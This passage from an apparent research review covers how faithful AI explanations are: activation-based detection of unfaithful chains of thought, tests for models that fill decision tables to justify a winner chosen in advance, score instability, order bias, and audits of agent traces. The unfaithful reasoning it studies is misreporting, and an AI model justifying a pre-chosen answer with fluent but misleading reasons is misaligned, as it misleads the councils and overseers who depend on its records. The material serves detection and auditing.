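Researchers can try to translate a model's activations instead of relying on its own account. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used activations from before the model wrote its first word to detect when a hint would shape its reasoning. Their method did at least as well as monitors that read the whole text.

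In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, presented a method called VERITAS. It is based on a technique that estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write later. VERITAS works as follows:

1. The researchers collect questions for which they have one chain of thought labelled faithful and another labelled unfaithful.
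2. They divide each text into phases and record the activations in every phase and layer.
3. They calculate the average difference between the faithful and the unfaithful activations, and find the words that best match it.
4. For a new chain of thought, they measure how strongly its activations match those words and how the match changes across layers and phases.
5. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the text as faithful or unfaithful.

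The output is a pattern of single words, so it doesn't explain why the model gave an answer. In unfaithful reasoning, words connected with the question's context faded early and words for explaining and reporting dominated, which would fit a model that had moved on to presenting a conclusion without working through the question. In faithful reasoning, the context words remained, and words for checking became more common later.

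Wang and colleagues measure success by balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful texts. Guessing scores 0.5. VERITAS averaged 0.749 on Qwen3 and 0.737 on Llama 3.1. A language model that only read Qwen3's texts averaged 0.575, so the activations contain information that the text does not.

An accuracy of about 0.75 is too low for judging individual reasons. Suppose 100 of 1,000 stated reasons are unfaithful and the method is right 75% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful reasons. It would flag 75 of the unfaithful reasons, but also 225 of the 900 faithful ones, so three out of four warnings would be false. The method also requires the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide. And because the classifier is trained on labelled examples, its results depend on the definition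 of faithfulness used to label them.

### Scores that suit a winner

The problem is most serious when it affects the whole table. A model might favour system B as soon as it has read the council's question, and then produce scores that make B win. This would have required only a small adjustment, since A would have won with a cost score of 5 instead of 4, and "the purchase price is high" would have been a reasonable comment on either score.

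Language models can plan ahead in this way. When Claude had to write a line of verse that rhymed with "grab it", Anthropic found that the model represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line, then wrote a line ending in that word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. Some of the evidence on early decisions also supports this, but it comes from questions with one answer, not tables with many scores.

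People do something similar. *Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language* (2025) describes a 2004 experiment in which people chose between job offers, and their preferences then shifted to fit the offer they had chosen.

The usual checks would not catch a table that a model had filled in to justify an option it had already chosen. Jansen proposes checking that the criteria are reasonable, that the weighting and sums are correct, and that the model recommends the option with the highest total, but such a table can meet all of these conditions. The written reasons may offer clues. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) lists patterns in reasoning that serves a biased choice, such as giving only the advantages of the chosen option, dismissing its disadvantages as minor without explanation, or inventing fears about the alternative. But a table has a cell for every advantage and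 disadvantage, so it can look balanced even when the scores are biased.

The decision might still be a good one, since in several of the experiments on AHP and checklists, models were more accurate when they answered directly. But the table gives the council the wrong idea of what would change the decision. If the supplier of system A cut its price, the council would expect A to win. A model that had favoured B all along could raise A's cost score and lower its benefit score in the next run, so B would still win.

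### How to test for it

There appears to be no published study that tests whether a language model chose the scores in a decision table to suit a winner. Such a study would not be difficult to run. Researchers could change something that should leave certain scores alone, and see whether those scores move:

| Change | Scores that should stay the same |
|---|---|
| Give the model different weights before it scores | All |
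| Mention that the mayor prefers system A | All |
| Replace the names of the systems and their makers with neutral labels | All, unless a name carries relevant information |
| Halve the price of system A | All except the cost scores |
| Score each cell in a separate prompt, without the weights or the other scores | All |

Changing the weights is especially revealing because a system's price does not depend on how much the council cares about cost. If B's cost score rises whenever cost gets more weight, so that B keeps winning, the model is probably adjusting the scores to fit a result. The sentence about the mayor would repeat the hint test on a table of scores. Researchers could see which scores changed and whether the reasons beside them mentioned the mayor.

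With an open-weight model, researchers could also train a probe to predict the winner before the model writes its first score. A correct prediction would be only weak evidence that an early preference determined the scores, because a clearly better option should win anyway. Steering the model towards the other option would be a stronger test. If the benefit, cost and risk scores all shifted to make that option win, each with a fluent new reason, this would show that an early preference can control both the scores and the stated reasons.

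All of these tests have confounds. Scores vary between identical runs, so researchers would first have to measure that variation. Hiding a manufacturer's name may also remove real knowledge about its reliability, and the model may recognise the product from its description anyway. Separate prompts prevent the model from comparing options, which can be a legitimate basis for a score. For example, a 4 out of 10 for cost may make sense only next to a cheaper rival.

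The closest evidence concerns the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. This is milder than choosing scores to fit a winner, but it would also make the criteria less independent than they appear in the table. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) studied language models that rate language learners' writing. A model's overall score correlated strongly with human ratings of individual aspects, such as logic, sometimes more strongly than the model's own scores for those aspects. The halo effect could explain this, but good writers also tend to do well on several aspects at once.

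*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by measuring the correlation that remained after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality. On one set of essays, this correlation was 0.19 for the typical language model and 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, it was 0.37 for the typical model and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. The models therefore seem less prone to the effect, but the comparison reversed under a different calibration, which gave the same human raters values of only 0.00 to 0.26. The study warns against comparing such figures across methods.

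As a precaution, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses a separate prompt for each criterion in its main runs. *Multi-Crit* (2025) compared separate prompts with a single prompt that covered all criteria and included an instruction not to let one judgement influence another. Switching to the single prompt affected some models more than others, so an organisation would have to test its own model.

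In both studies, the model saw everything it was judging, so it could form a general impression even when asked about one criterion. A stricter version would use a separate prompt for each cell, showing the model only the relevant facts under a neutral label. The school heating table would need six prompts, and a table with ten options and eight criteria would need 80. A model that sees neither the weights nor the other scores can hardly steer the total towards a particular winner, so separate scoring is a useful safeguard even before anyone has measured how often models choose a winner first and then fill in scores to match. It would not make the reason beside each score faithful, because the model could still produce an 8 in one way and explain it in another, as it did with 36 + 59.

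## How stable are the scores and weights the model supplies?

In the school heating example, system B beat system A by 6.3 to 6.2, with weights of 0.5 for benefit, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for risk. Suppose the model had put slightly more weight on benefit and less on cost. A scores 8 on benefit and 4 on cost, so it gains 4 points per unit of weight moved. B scores 6 and 7, so it loses 1. The gap closes by 5 points per unit, which means that moving

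0.1 / 5 = 0.02

of weight produces a tie. With weights of 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, both systems get 6.28. If any more weight moves, A wins.

The result is just as sensitive to the scores. Raising any one of A's three scores by a point, or lowering any one of B's, also makes A win. Code would add up either table correctly, so how far the council can rely on B's win depends on how much the model's weights and scores change for reasons unrelated to heating, such as a new run, a different order of options or a discussion among agents.

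### Agents that discuss their scores

*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems...* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tested such weights on two hospital planning problems. One was scheduling appointments at a clinic. Three agents, prompted to take the perspectives of patients, doctors and schedulers, rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime from 1 to 9. Software then scaled each agent's scores into weights that add up to 1. All three agents used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters.

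The researchers wrote ten descriptions of a clinic's day and altered them. One version added 25 to 40 minutes to the average waiting time, another raised the projected overtime and set the clock later, and a third left out the description. They collected 2,400 responses across these three versions and the unaltered one.

These first scores changed as expected. Longer waits raised the importance of waiting time by 0.5 to 0.7 points, depending on the agent, and the overtime version raised the importance of overtime by 1.7 to 3.0 points. Each agent also gave the criterion closest to its role clearly more weight than the other two agents gave it on average. This was true in all 12 comparisons, which covered three agents in four versions.

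The agents then revised their scores over three rounds. In one variant they saw only each other's scores, and in another they also exchanged reasons and objections. Their prompts included instructions to stay faithful to their roles and not to change scores just to reach a consensus. For comparison, code that didn't use the model moved every score 35% of the way towards the group average each round.

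| Procedure | Role difference clearly positive | Unclear | Clearly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents exchange scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Agents exchange scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Code averages the scores | 12 | 0 | 0 |

After either kind of discussion without a clinic description, for example, the patients' agent gave waiting time less weight than the other two agents did. Averaging moves all scores towards the average by the same proportion, so it never changes their order. The change in order therefore shows that the discussion did more than produce a compromise, though it is not evidence of good judgement.

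Discussion also made the agents respond less to the clinic's situation. The average effect of longer waits fell from 0.59 points to 0.29 when the agents exchanged scores and to 0.19 when they exchanged arguments. Discussion didn't reliably bring the agents closer to agreement. In the overtime version, their weights were about twice as far apart after discussion as before.

In the last two rounds with arguments, 96% of valid responses cited another agent's argument. But when the researchers raised the waiting time, only 9.4% of valid responses listed it among the facts used, compared with 3.4% when they left it unchanged. These lists are stated reasons, so they may omit facts that influenced the scores.

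The change in weights affected the schedule that Boresta and colleagues made for seven patients. For the unaltered descriptions, the average weights from before the discussion gave a schedule in which patients waited 86 minutes in total and the doctor had no idle time or overtime. With the weights from after either kind of discussion, the total wait fell to 23 minutes, but the doctor had 25 minutes of idle time and 16 minutes of overtime.

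One possible reason is that discussion pulls agents back towards the model's default view. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that the majority position after a discussion usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. Discussion doesn't have this effect in every design. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which used larger models, agents representing different stakeholders responded to a moderator's proposal and never reached full consensus because each demanded a different change.

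QOC does not need a discussion, because its formula already averages the agents' scores. Jansen and Pehlke also want to analyse how far these scores diverge, and discussion beforehand could distort the differences.

### The option that comes first

The other planning problem concerned an emergency department with a separate unit for minor injuries. Opening the unit for longer shortens waits but uses more resources. The researchers took 11 plans from an earlier simulation study, none of which beat another on both waiting time and opening hours. They had agents choose between two plans at a time and inferred the weights from the choices instead of asking for them directly. They presented each pair in both orders.

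They fitted this formula to the choices:

probability of choosing the plan with shorter waits = σ(θ₁ × Δw − θ₂ × Δc + γ × z)

Δw is that plan's advantage in waiting time and Δc is its extra opening hours, both on a common scale. z is 1 if the plan comes first and −1 if it comes second, so γ measures the effect of the order. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The weight on waiting time is θ₁ / (θ₁ + θ₂).

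The researchers fitted the formula to 24 pairs, then tested whether it predicted choices on the other 31 better than a formula that used only the order. They used two versions of Qwen3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and switched off the models' extended reasoning mode.

| Model and role | Chose the first plan | Same choice in both orders | Weight on waiting time (95% interval) | Outcomes clearly improved prediction |
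|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patients | 87% | 26% | 0.70 (0.00–1.00) | No |
| 9B, doctors | 90% | 19% | 1.00 (0.00–1.00) | No |
| 9B, operations | 85% | 23% | 1.00 (0.55–1.00) | No |
| 27B, patients | 82% | 35% | 0.75 (0.71–1.00) | Yes |
| 27B, doctors | 82% | 29% | 0.72 (0.67–1.00) | No |
| 27B, operations | 69% | 61% | 0.64 (0.58–0.80) | Yes |

An agent that ignored the order of the plans would choose the first one about half the time. Repeating a question with the plans in the same order gave the same answer 75% to 90% of the time, so random variation between runs explains only part of the inconsistency.

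In a further test, one plan had both shorter waits and shorter opening hours. The smaller model still chose the worse plan in six of 30 cases, always when the better plan came second. The larger model made no mistakes when one plan was better in every respect, but the order still had a strong influence when each plan had an advantage, which is when people need weights.

### Stronger models

Leading models are far more capable than the ones in these experiments, and nobody appears to have repeated the clinic test on them. On questions with a right answer, however, order effects are now often small. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 98.8% of 1,037 law school admission questions correctly with the answers in their original order and 98.7% with them shuffled.

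In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer to each of four positions in turn. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 8.1 percentage points when it answered directly, but by only 1.5 when prompted to think step by step. Position had almost no effect on the accuracy of models that reason at length in these tests. Without extended reasoning, even a strong model could still be affected in some settings. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 in Chinese.

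Strong models may be less stable on questions with no right answer, such as a choice between shorter waits and fewer opening hours. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, had four models choose which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update to an AI assistant should improve. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed nearly half of their choices when the two qualities swapped places. Yazan had turned reasoning off, so the results don't show how much it would have helped.

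A strong model may also fill in a missing weighting without mentioning it. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, had OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol compare pairs of answers in which each was better on at least one criterion, without telling it how to trade the criteria off. The model picked a winner in 176 of 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption that decided the result. When the instructions told it to withhold a verdict in such cases, it always did. A council that leaves the weights open can expect the model to choose some, and needs to require it to write them down.

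### How much do people's scores vary?

People's scores vary as well. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated language models' interpretations of what someone had said. The reliability of one person's ratings was between 0.49 and 0.55, so only about half of the variation reflected differences between the texts. Averages over several people were acceptably reliable. On other tasks people agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.97.

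Pan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect a decision. In their data, four people compared two AI-written answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also gave an overall preference. A fixed rule named a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When the rule used a person's own scores, it contradicted that person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases. When it used the average scores of the other three people, it contradicted that preference in 780 cases, or 29%. People's overall preferences closely followed their own scores, but they disagreed about the scores.

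Order affects people too. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people choosing from randomly ordered lists showed a stronger position bias than AI agents did.

Demanding perfectly stable scores from a model would therefore be unfair. But some of the variation among people reflects real differences of opinion, which a council may want to know about. The council learns nothing about two options from a preference that reverses when their order is switched, whether the preference comes from a person or a model.

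### Repeated runs and both orders

The simplest remedy is to run the procedure several times and see which entries change. Pehlke and Jansen ran Vester's method 100 times, though mainly to compare the factors and their roles with a human study. In a small check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a language model judged twice whether answers met certain criteria and gave the same verdict in 71 of 82 cases.

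Narrower questions produce more stable answers. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash graded 435 geometry exams four times, using 28 yes-or-no criteria. For criteria about equations, coordinates or numerical results, all four runs usually agreed on more than 96% of the exams. Agreement was lowest, at 88% and 92%, for two criteria about whether a student's written proof was sufficient. A council could replace a risk score from 0 to 10 with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system has a ten-year warranty.

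Averaging over runs reduces random variation, but measuring a narrow lead precisely takes many runs. Suppose each of the six heating scores varies independently from run to run, with a standard deviation of one point. B's lead then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²)), or about 0.87 points. The council would need about 300 runs to estimate the average lead to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence, so it would be more sensible to report a tie.

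More runs don't remove an order effect, because the same order pushes every run in the same direction. Presenting both orders cancels the effect on average. Yazan counted a pair as a tie if the choice changed with the order, which avoids a false winner but may leave little information. If Boresta and colleagues had done the same for the doctors' agent on the smaller model, 25 of the 31 test pairs would have been ties. A list of ten options has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so an organisation can test only a sample. Scoring each option in a separate prompt avoids the problem, but then the model can't compare the options.

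A system that averages agents' scores without discussion can preserve their initial differences by storing each agent's scores as well as the average. But agents that use the same model can still make the same mistakes.

### Ranges of weights

The record can report how far the weights could change before another option wins, instead of a single set of weights. If the council keeps the weights for cost and risk in their ratio of 3 to 2, B wins as long as benefit has less than about 52.4% of the total weight. A councillor who thinks benefit should count for 60% can see that this weight would mean choosing A.

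Pan and colleagues propose naming a winner only if the same option wins under every permitted weighting. Suppose the council has agreed only that benefit matters most, then cost, then risk. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fit that order and put B first, but weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 also fit and put A first, by 6.9 to 6.2. Under this rule, the table has no winner until the council settles how much more weight benefit should get than cost and risk.

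The rule can settle most decisions. Pan and colleagues applied it to 30,425 comparisons that people had scored on four criteria, allowing each criterion a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, and it produced a winner in 80% of them. But the result depends on the permitted range of weights, which someone has to justify.

Robust optimisation always makes a choice. It looks at each option's worst result over a range of weights and picks the option whose worst result is best:

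robust choice = the option k with the highest value of min over w of Σⱼ wⱼ × e(k, j)

Here w is any permitted set of weights, and e(k, j) is option k's score on criterion j. Suppose the weight on benefit can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, and cost gets the remaining weight. A's total then ranges from 6.0 to 6.4 and B's from 6.25 to 6.35, so B is the robust choice.

Boresta and colleagues compared this approach with using average weights. The two methods selected different schedules in 10 of 16 comparisons for the clinic and different plans in 5 of 6 for the emergency department. For the patients' agent run on the larger model, the robust plan had 18 fewer opening hours a week than the average-weight plan, and the average wait was about a minute longer.

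A change in the best plan can matter little. For the larger model's operations agent, two ways of estimating the weight on waiting time gave 0.645 and 0.662, on either side of 0.658, where the best plan changed. But under the average weight, the robust plan's total was only 0.2% worse than the other plan's, so either plan would be acceptable by the chosen criteria.

Robust optimisation is also less informative when its range is wide. For the patients' and doctors' agents run on the smaller model, the range was 0 to 1, so the method chose the same plan for both without using anything specific to either role. The method protects against the worst case, so in the heating example it favours B, whose scores are nearly even, over A, whose total depends more on the weights. A council might reasonably accept that risk and choose A.

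### Why a stable score can still be wrong

A model's verdicts can be stable because it makes the same mistake every time. Pan and colleagues told six smaller models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The instructions were to withhold a verdict if each answer was better on at least one criterion, and not to count which answer won on more criteria. The models gave a verdict anyway in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases. When the researchers swapped the two answers, 577 of these verdicts stayed the same, and in all 577 the model had picked the answer that won on more criteria. In further tests, models with reasoning turned on almost never made this mistake.

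However, a model can follow the rule and still give the wrong scores. The researchers also used pairs for which four people agreed that each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion. The instructions again told GPT-6.1-sol to withhold a verdict in such cases, but it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses. Each of these verdicts followed correctly from the model's own scores, which differed from those of all four people.

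Different models can also disagree. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), four models scored the same 104 texts with the same instructions, and their scores correlated at only 0.43 to 0.54 on average, depending on the criterion. The order of the top three systems depended on which model did the scoring. Even if each model gave the same scores every time, we couldn't tell from that which model was right.

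A good consistency ratio in AHP doesn't show that the model's judgements are right. It may not even show that the original judgements were consistent, because some systems revise them to improve the ratio. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) revises contradictory comparisons until the ratio is low enough or a set number of rounds has passed. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts them automatically and generates new ones if they still fail the check.

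Suppose a model always gives system A an 8 for benefit because it overestimates how much that type of heating saves. The same error will then affect every run, whatever the order or weights. To find it, the council would need to compare the 8 with evidence from outside the table, such as the heating bills of a school that already uses the system.

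## What can an outsider check, and do people judge better with these explanations?

Suppose the company that sells heating system A wants to challenge the council's choice of system B, and has the council's table but no access to the language model. It can still add up the scores again, compare the recorded price with its own quote, and object that the table leaves out noise. Someone who was refused a loan and has a list of SHAP values can do much less, because confirming even one value requires access to the bank's model.

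| Explanation | Check | Errors it can reveal | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Calculate the values again | Miscalculated or altered values | The model, the applicant's data, the comparison data and the method's settings |
| Attribution | Remove the highest-ranked features and rerun the model | A ranking that doesn't match the model's behaviour | Permission to run the model on altered inputs |
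| Decision record | Redo the arithmetic | Wrong totals or the wrong winner | The record and the formula |
| Decision record | Look up the cited facts | False or outdated facts | The record and the sources |
| Decision record | Look for missing options and criteria | Gaps in the analysis | The record and knowledge of the subject |
| Decision record | Change one input and run the procedure again | Scores that move when they shouldn't, or don't move when they should | The same model, prompts and settings |

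### Checking an attribution

An auditor who recalculates a SHAP value needs the bank's comparison data as well as its model, because the value depends on whose records the software uses to fill in unknown features. If the results match, the bank did the calculation correctly, but the applicant may still draw the wrong conclusion from the value.

The removal test checks the feature ranking against the model's behaviour. *XAI-ARENA* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which software removes the features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the early removals cause most of the change in the model's output.

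In the loan example, removing the income lowers the score from 80 to 40 and removing the mortgage lowers it to 70, so the test supports SHAP's ranking of income first. But 70 is below the bank's threshold of 75, so removing the mortgage also changes the outcome, even though its SHAP value is zero. An auditor should therefore test low-ranked features too.

### Checking a decision record

The company needs only a calculator to confirm B's lead of 0.1, but ordinary code rarely adds up wrongly, so this step is the least likely to contain an error. The scores are more likely to be wrong, and an outsider can check them only as far as they rest on facts. If the record lists system A's price as 200,000 euros and the company quoted 170,000, anyone can confirm the mistake. But nobody can check a price recorded only as "high." The council can make its table much easier to check by requiring a figure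 and a source beside each score.

A reader can spot a missing option only if they know it exists. A heating engineer would notice that the council never considered a heat pump, but a parent at the school might not. A list of attributions can also reveal a gap, as when a judge sees that a risk score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. But the attributions explain a single output, so they don't list alternatives, such as a smaller loan, that a reader could check for missing options.

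Rerunning the procedure with one input changed is the most informative check and the hardest to arrange. The company could ask what happens if system A costs 30,000 euros less. Because scores vary between identical runs, it would have to compare several runs at each price. It would also need the exact prompts and the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn before the dispute arises.

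### An error in a printed formula

Some errors are detectable without running anything, such as the use of row totals instead of column totals in the AHP weight formula that Han and colleagues print. To see why this reverses the ranking, take three criteria with true weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose the comparisons match these weights perfectly, so that aᵢⱼ = wᵢ/wⱼ. Dividing by the row total gives

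(wᵢ/wⱼ) / Σₖ (wᵢ/wₖ) = (1/wⱼ) / Σₖ (1/wₖ)

The wᵢ cancels out, so every row has the same entries. The formula then averages each column, which gives criterion j a weight proportional to 1/wⱼ. The three weights are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67, so the least important criterion now counts most.

The paper's appendix has another version, which also divides each entry by its row total but then adds up each row. These sums are always 1, so all the criteria get the same weight.

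These mistakes don't show that the experiments used the wrong weights, because the prompts contain neither formula. The prompts instruct the models to compare the criteria in pairs but don't specify the calculation. To find out what the models calculated, an outsider would need the comparisons and weights from each run, which a decision record should contain.

### What an outsider cannot confirm

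Someone who has only the explanation cannot confirm that it describes how the decision was made. A bank could decide with one model and calculate the SHAP values from another, or a council could choose system B in a private meeting and produce the table afterwards. The figures could still be consistent in both cases.

Selective reporting is just as hard to detect. Suppose the two heating systems are so close that each wins half of the runs. An official who prefers system A and runs the procedure three times has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting at least one table that favours it. The official could then publish that table and delete the others. A bank could do something similar with attributions, because different methods often explain the same decision differently.

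An independent auditor could make this harder by receiving the prompts and settings in advance and every result as soon as it appears. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the reason given for a score had produced it, since a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced the score.

### Following an agent's steps

For an agent that takes many steps, the counterpart of a decision record is an execution trace, a log of its actions and the information it received. Chaduvula and colleagues found these traces more useful than attributions for diagnosing failed runs, but their experiment did not compare the two directly.

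GPT-5 marked six kinds of error in the logs of 50 airline tasks and 33 web tasks. The researchers then trained a simple formula to predict from these six marks whether an airline task had succeeded, and applied SHAP, an attribution method, to the formula. SHAP had no access to the agent's inputs or individual steps, so it could not have found the step where a run went wrong. The result shows the limits of this use of SHAP, not of attribution methods for agents in general.

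The evidence about the logs is also limited. The published percentages imply that the agent lost track of the state of the task in 10 of 19 failed airline runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. With so few runs and several kinds of error to compare, chance may account for part of the difference. Another table in the paper lists 22 failures and 28 successes for these tasks, rather than 19 and 31. Errors in the log also don't necessarily cause failure. GPT-5 marked incorrect use of tools in 45% of the successful airline runs and 32% of the failed ones.

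Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, had people read some of the logs. Their system turns a log into a structured report and then into a short narrative:

1. A language model splits the user's request into requirements. If the user asks which of two bands formed first, the requirements could be the year each band formed.
2. For each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled and which evidence in the log supports them. It has to point to a specific log entry for each claim.
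3. Code rejects claims that point to a missing or unsuitable entry.
4. Code compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence. If the agent acted as if it knew the year a band formed but the log contains no evidence for it, the code labels that requirement "ungrounded". Other labels cover evidence that the agent received but did not act on.
5. A language model writes the narrative from this report, without going back to the log.

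Vineis and colleagues collected 548 logs from three agents that used tools to answer questions. A person filled in the same kind of report by hand for 32 of these logs. The system's reports matched an average of 81.6% of the entries in the human reports. When the researchers gave a language model the log and the empty form in a single prompt, its reports matched 6.1%.

The very low figure is partly due to the strict matching rule, which counted a whole entry as wrong if one detail was wrong. Both methods used the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger one might do better with a single prompt. Still, the difference supports Jansen and Pehlke's idea of giving a model small tasks and using code for the rest. It also suggests that giving a model the right headings does not ensure that it fills in the form accurately.

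The reports have the same limit as decision records. A pointer to a web page shows that the agent retrieved the page, but not that the page is accurate. If the agent relied on something that isn't in the log, the report can only mark the gap.

### Language models as judges of explanations

Reading hundreds of explanations is slow, so researchers often have a language model grade them. Vineis and colleagues compared such a judge with human raters. Of the 23 narratives that a model had written directly from the log, people rated 22% positively overall, while the judge rated 83% positively. The judge rejected only 3 of the 18 that people had rated negatively.

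The judge was better at finding unfaithful narratives when it could compare them with the system's structured report. Across 86 narratives of all kinds, it flagged 14 of the 16 that people considered unfaithful to the log. It also flagged about 20 of the 70 that people had accepted, so a person would still have to review its objections.

XAI-Arena applies the same idea to attributions and other traditional explanations. Fleischhauer and colleagues collected 17,252 sets of ratings from GPT-5.4, which rated explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, on eight qualities such as clarity and faithfulness. They also asked 48 people to rate explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would leave. The correlation between people's ratings and GPT-5.4's was 0.69 across 32 average ratings (four explanations on eight qualities).

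GPT-5.4's ratings of faithfulness had almost no correlation with the removal test (−0.13) but a strong one with how stable an explanation was (0.75). The researchers point out that the correlation with stability may reflect a difference between SHAP and LIME, since SHAP was generally more stable and received higher ratings. GPT-5.4 could not run the model being explained, and its prompt named the explanation method, so it may have rated how faithful an explanation seemed, which is closer to plausibility.

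### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

A good rating also doesn't show that an explanation improves decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, most of whom had no background in machine learning. Each person assessed ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time.

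One group saw only the advice. A second group also had a dashboard with SHAP, counterfactuals and three other explanation methods. Two groups got the same explanations from a chatbot with a fixed menu of questions. For one of these groups, the chatbot also commented on the features the person had considered important. The last group could ask anything of a GPT-4 chatbot, which used the same explanation methods to write its replies.

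| Group | Correct final decisions | Agreed with the AI | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 57% | 35% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% | 50% | 34 min |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 89% | 23% | 60% | 52 min |
| Menu chatbot with comments | 64% | 85% | 26% | 52% | 45 min |
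| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 11% | 48% | 62 min |

People with explanations agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. They corrected more of their own mistakes but also gave up more of their right answers, so accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group was less accurate than the AI's advice, which was right in 70% of cases.

The GPT-4 chatbot had the worst effect on people's willingness to keep a right answer. Its users also took almost three times as long as the group without explanations, and were worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which features most influenced the AI. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a system better than they do. This suggests a risk for a bank that wants a language model to put SHAP values into words. Customers may like the result, but a loan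 officer who relies on it could become less likely to notice a mistake.

The AI gave each person only three wrong recommendations, so the figures for how often people kept a right answer are based on few decisions per person. Experienced loan officers might also resist bad advice more often than these participants did.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied explanations that a language model gives for its own answers. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The participants saw a fictional AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

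| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average over right and wrong answers from Theta. It is low partly because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. That may also be why people agreed with so many of the wrong answers.

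Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, people rated the justifications for wrong answers 5.51 out of 7 on average and those for right answers 5.52. They evidently couldn't tell from the quality of an explanation whether to trust the answer.

Showing people sources without an explanation reduced their agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, although they opened a source in only about 28% of those cases. Adding an explanation removed most of this benefit. People who got both opened the sources only slightly less often, so the loss may not be mainly because the explanation made checking them seem less necessary.

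Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, but then gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share only about half. Readers could use those figures to find the mistake themselves. People were less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contained such a contradiction. However, only three of the 12 questions had one, and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

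### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory that fits these results. It argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the system or solve the maze themselves. If the system draws the path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way through.

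One review of 29 tasks from earlier studies checked whether people working with an AI system did better than either people or the AI alone. They did in all five tasks where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, which included mazes and trivia questions. They did not in 21 of the other 24 tasks. In the remaining three, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but this was also true when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence, without explanations.

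The evidence covers only five tasks, and Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified which explanations allowed verification. But the theory explains why SHAP often fails to help. A large positive SHAP value for income shows what influenced the prediction, but it doesn't help a loan officer confirm that the applicant will repay.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant when an explanation is used to check an answer. A reader can verify a path through a maze without knowing how the system found it. They accept, though, that faithful explanations may be useful for finding faults in a model. An applicant who suspects that a postcode affected the decision also needs a faithful explanation.

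The council can confirm that B's total follows from the scores, but that doesn't show that B is the better heating system. According to Fok and Weld's theory, the table should help the council judge the recommendation if the scores rest on prices, measurements and other facts it can look up. If the model produced most of the scores without such facts, the table may only make the recommendation more convincing.

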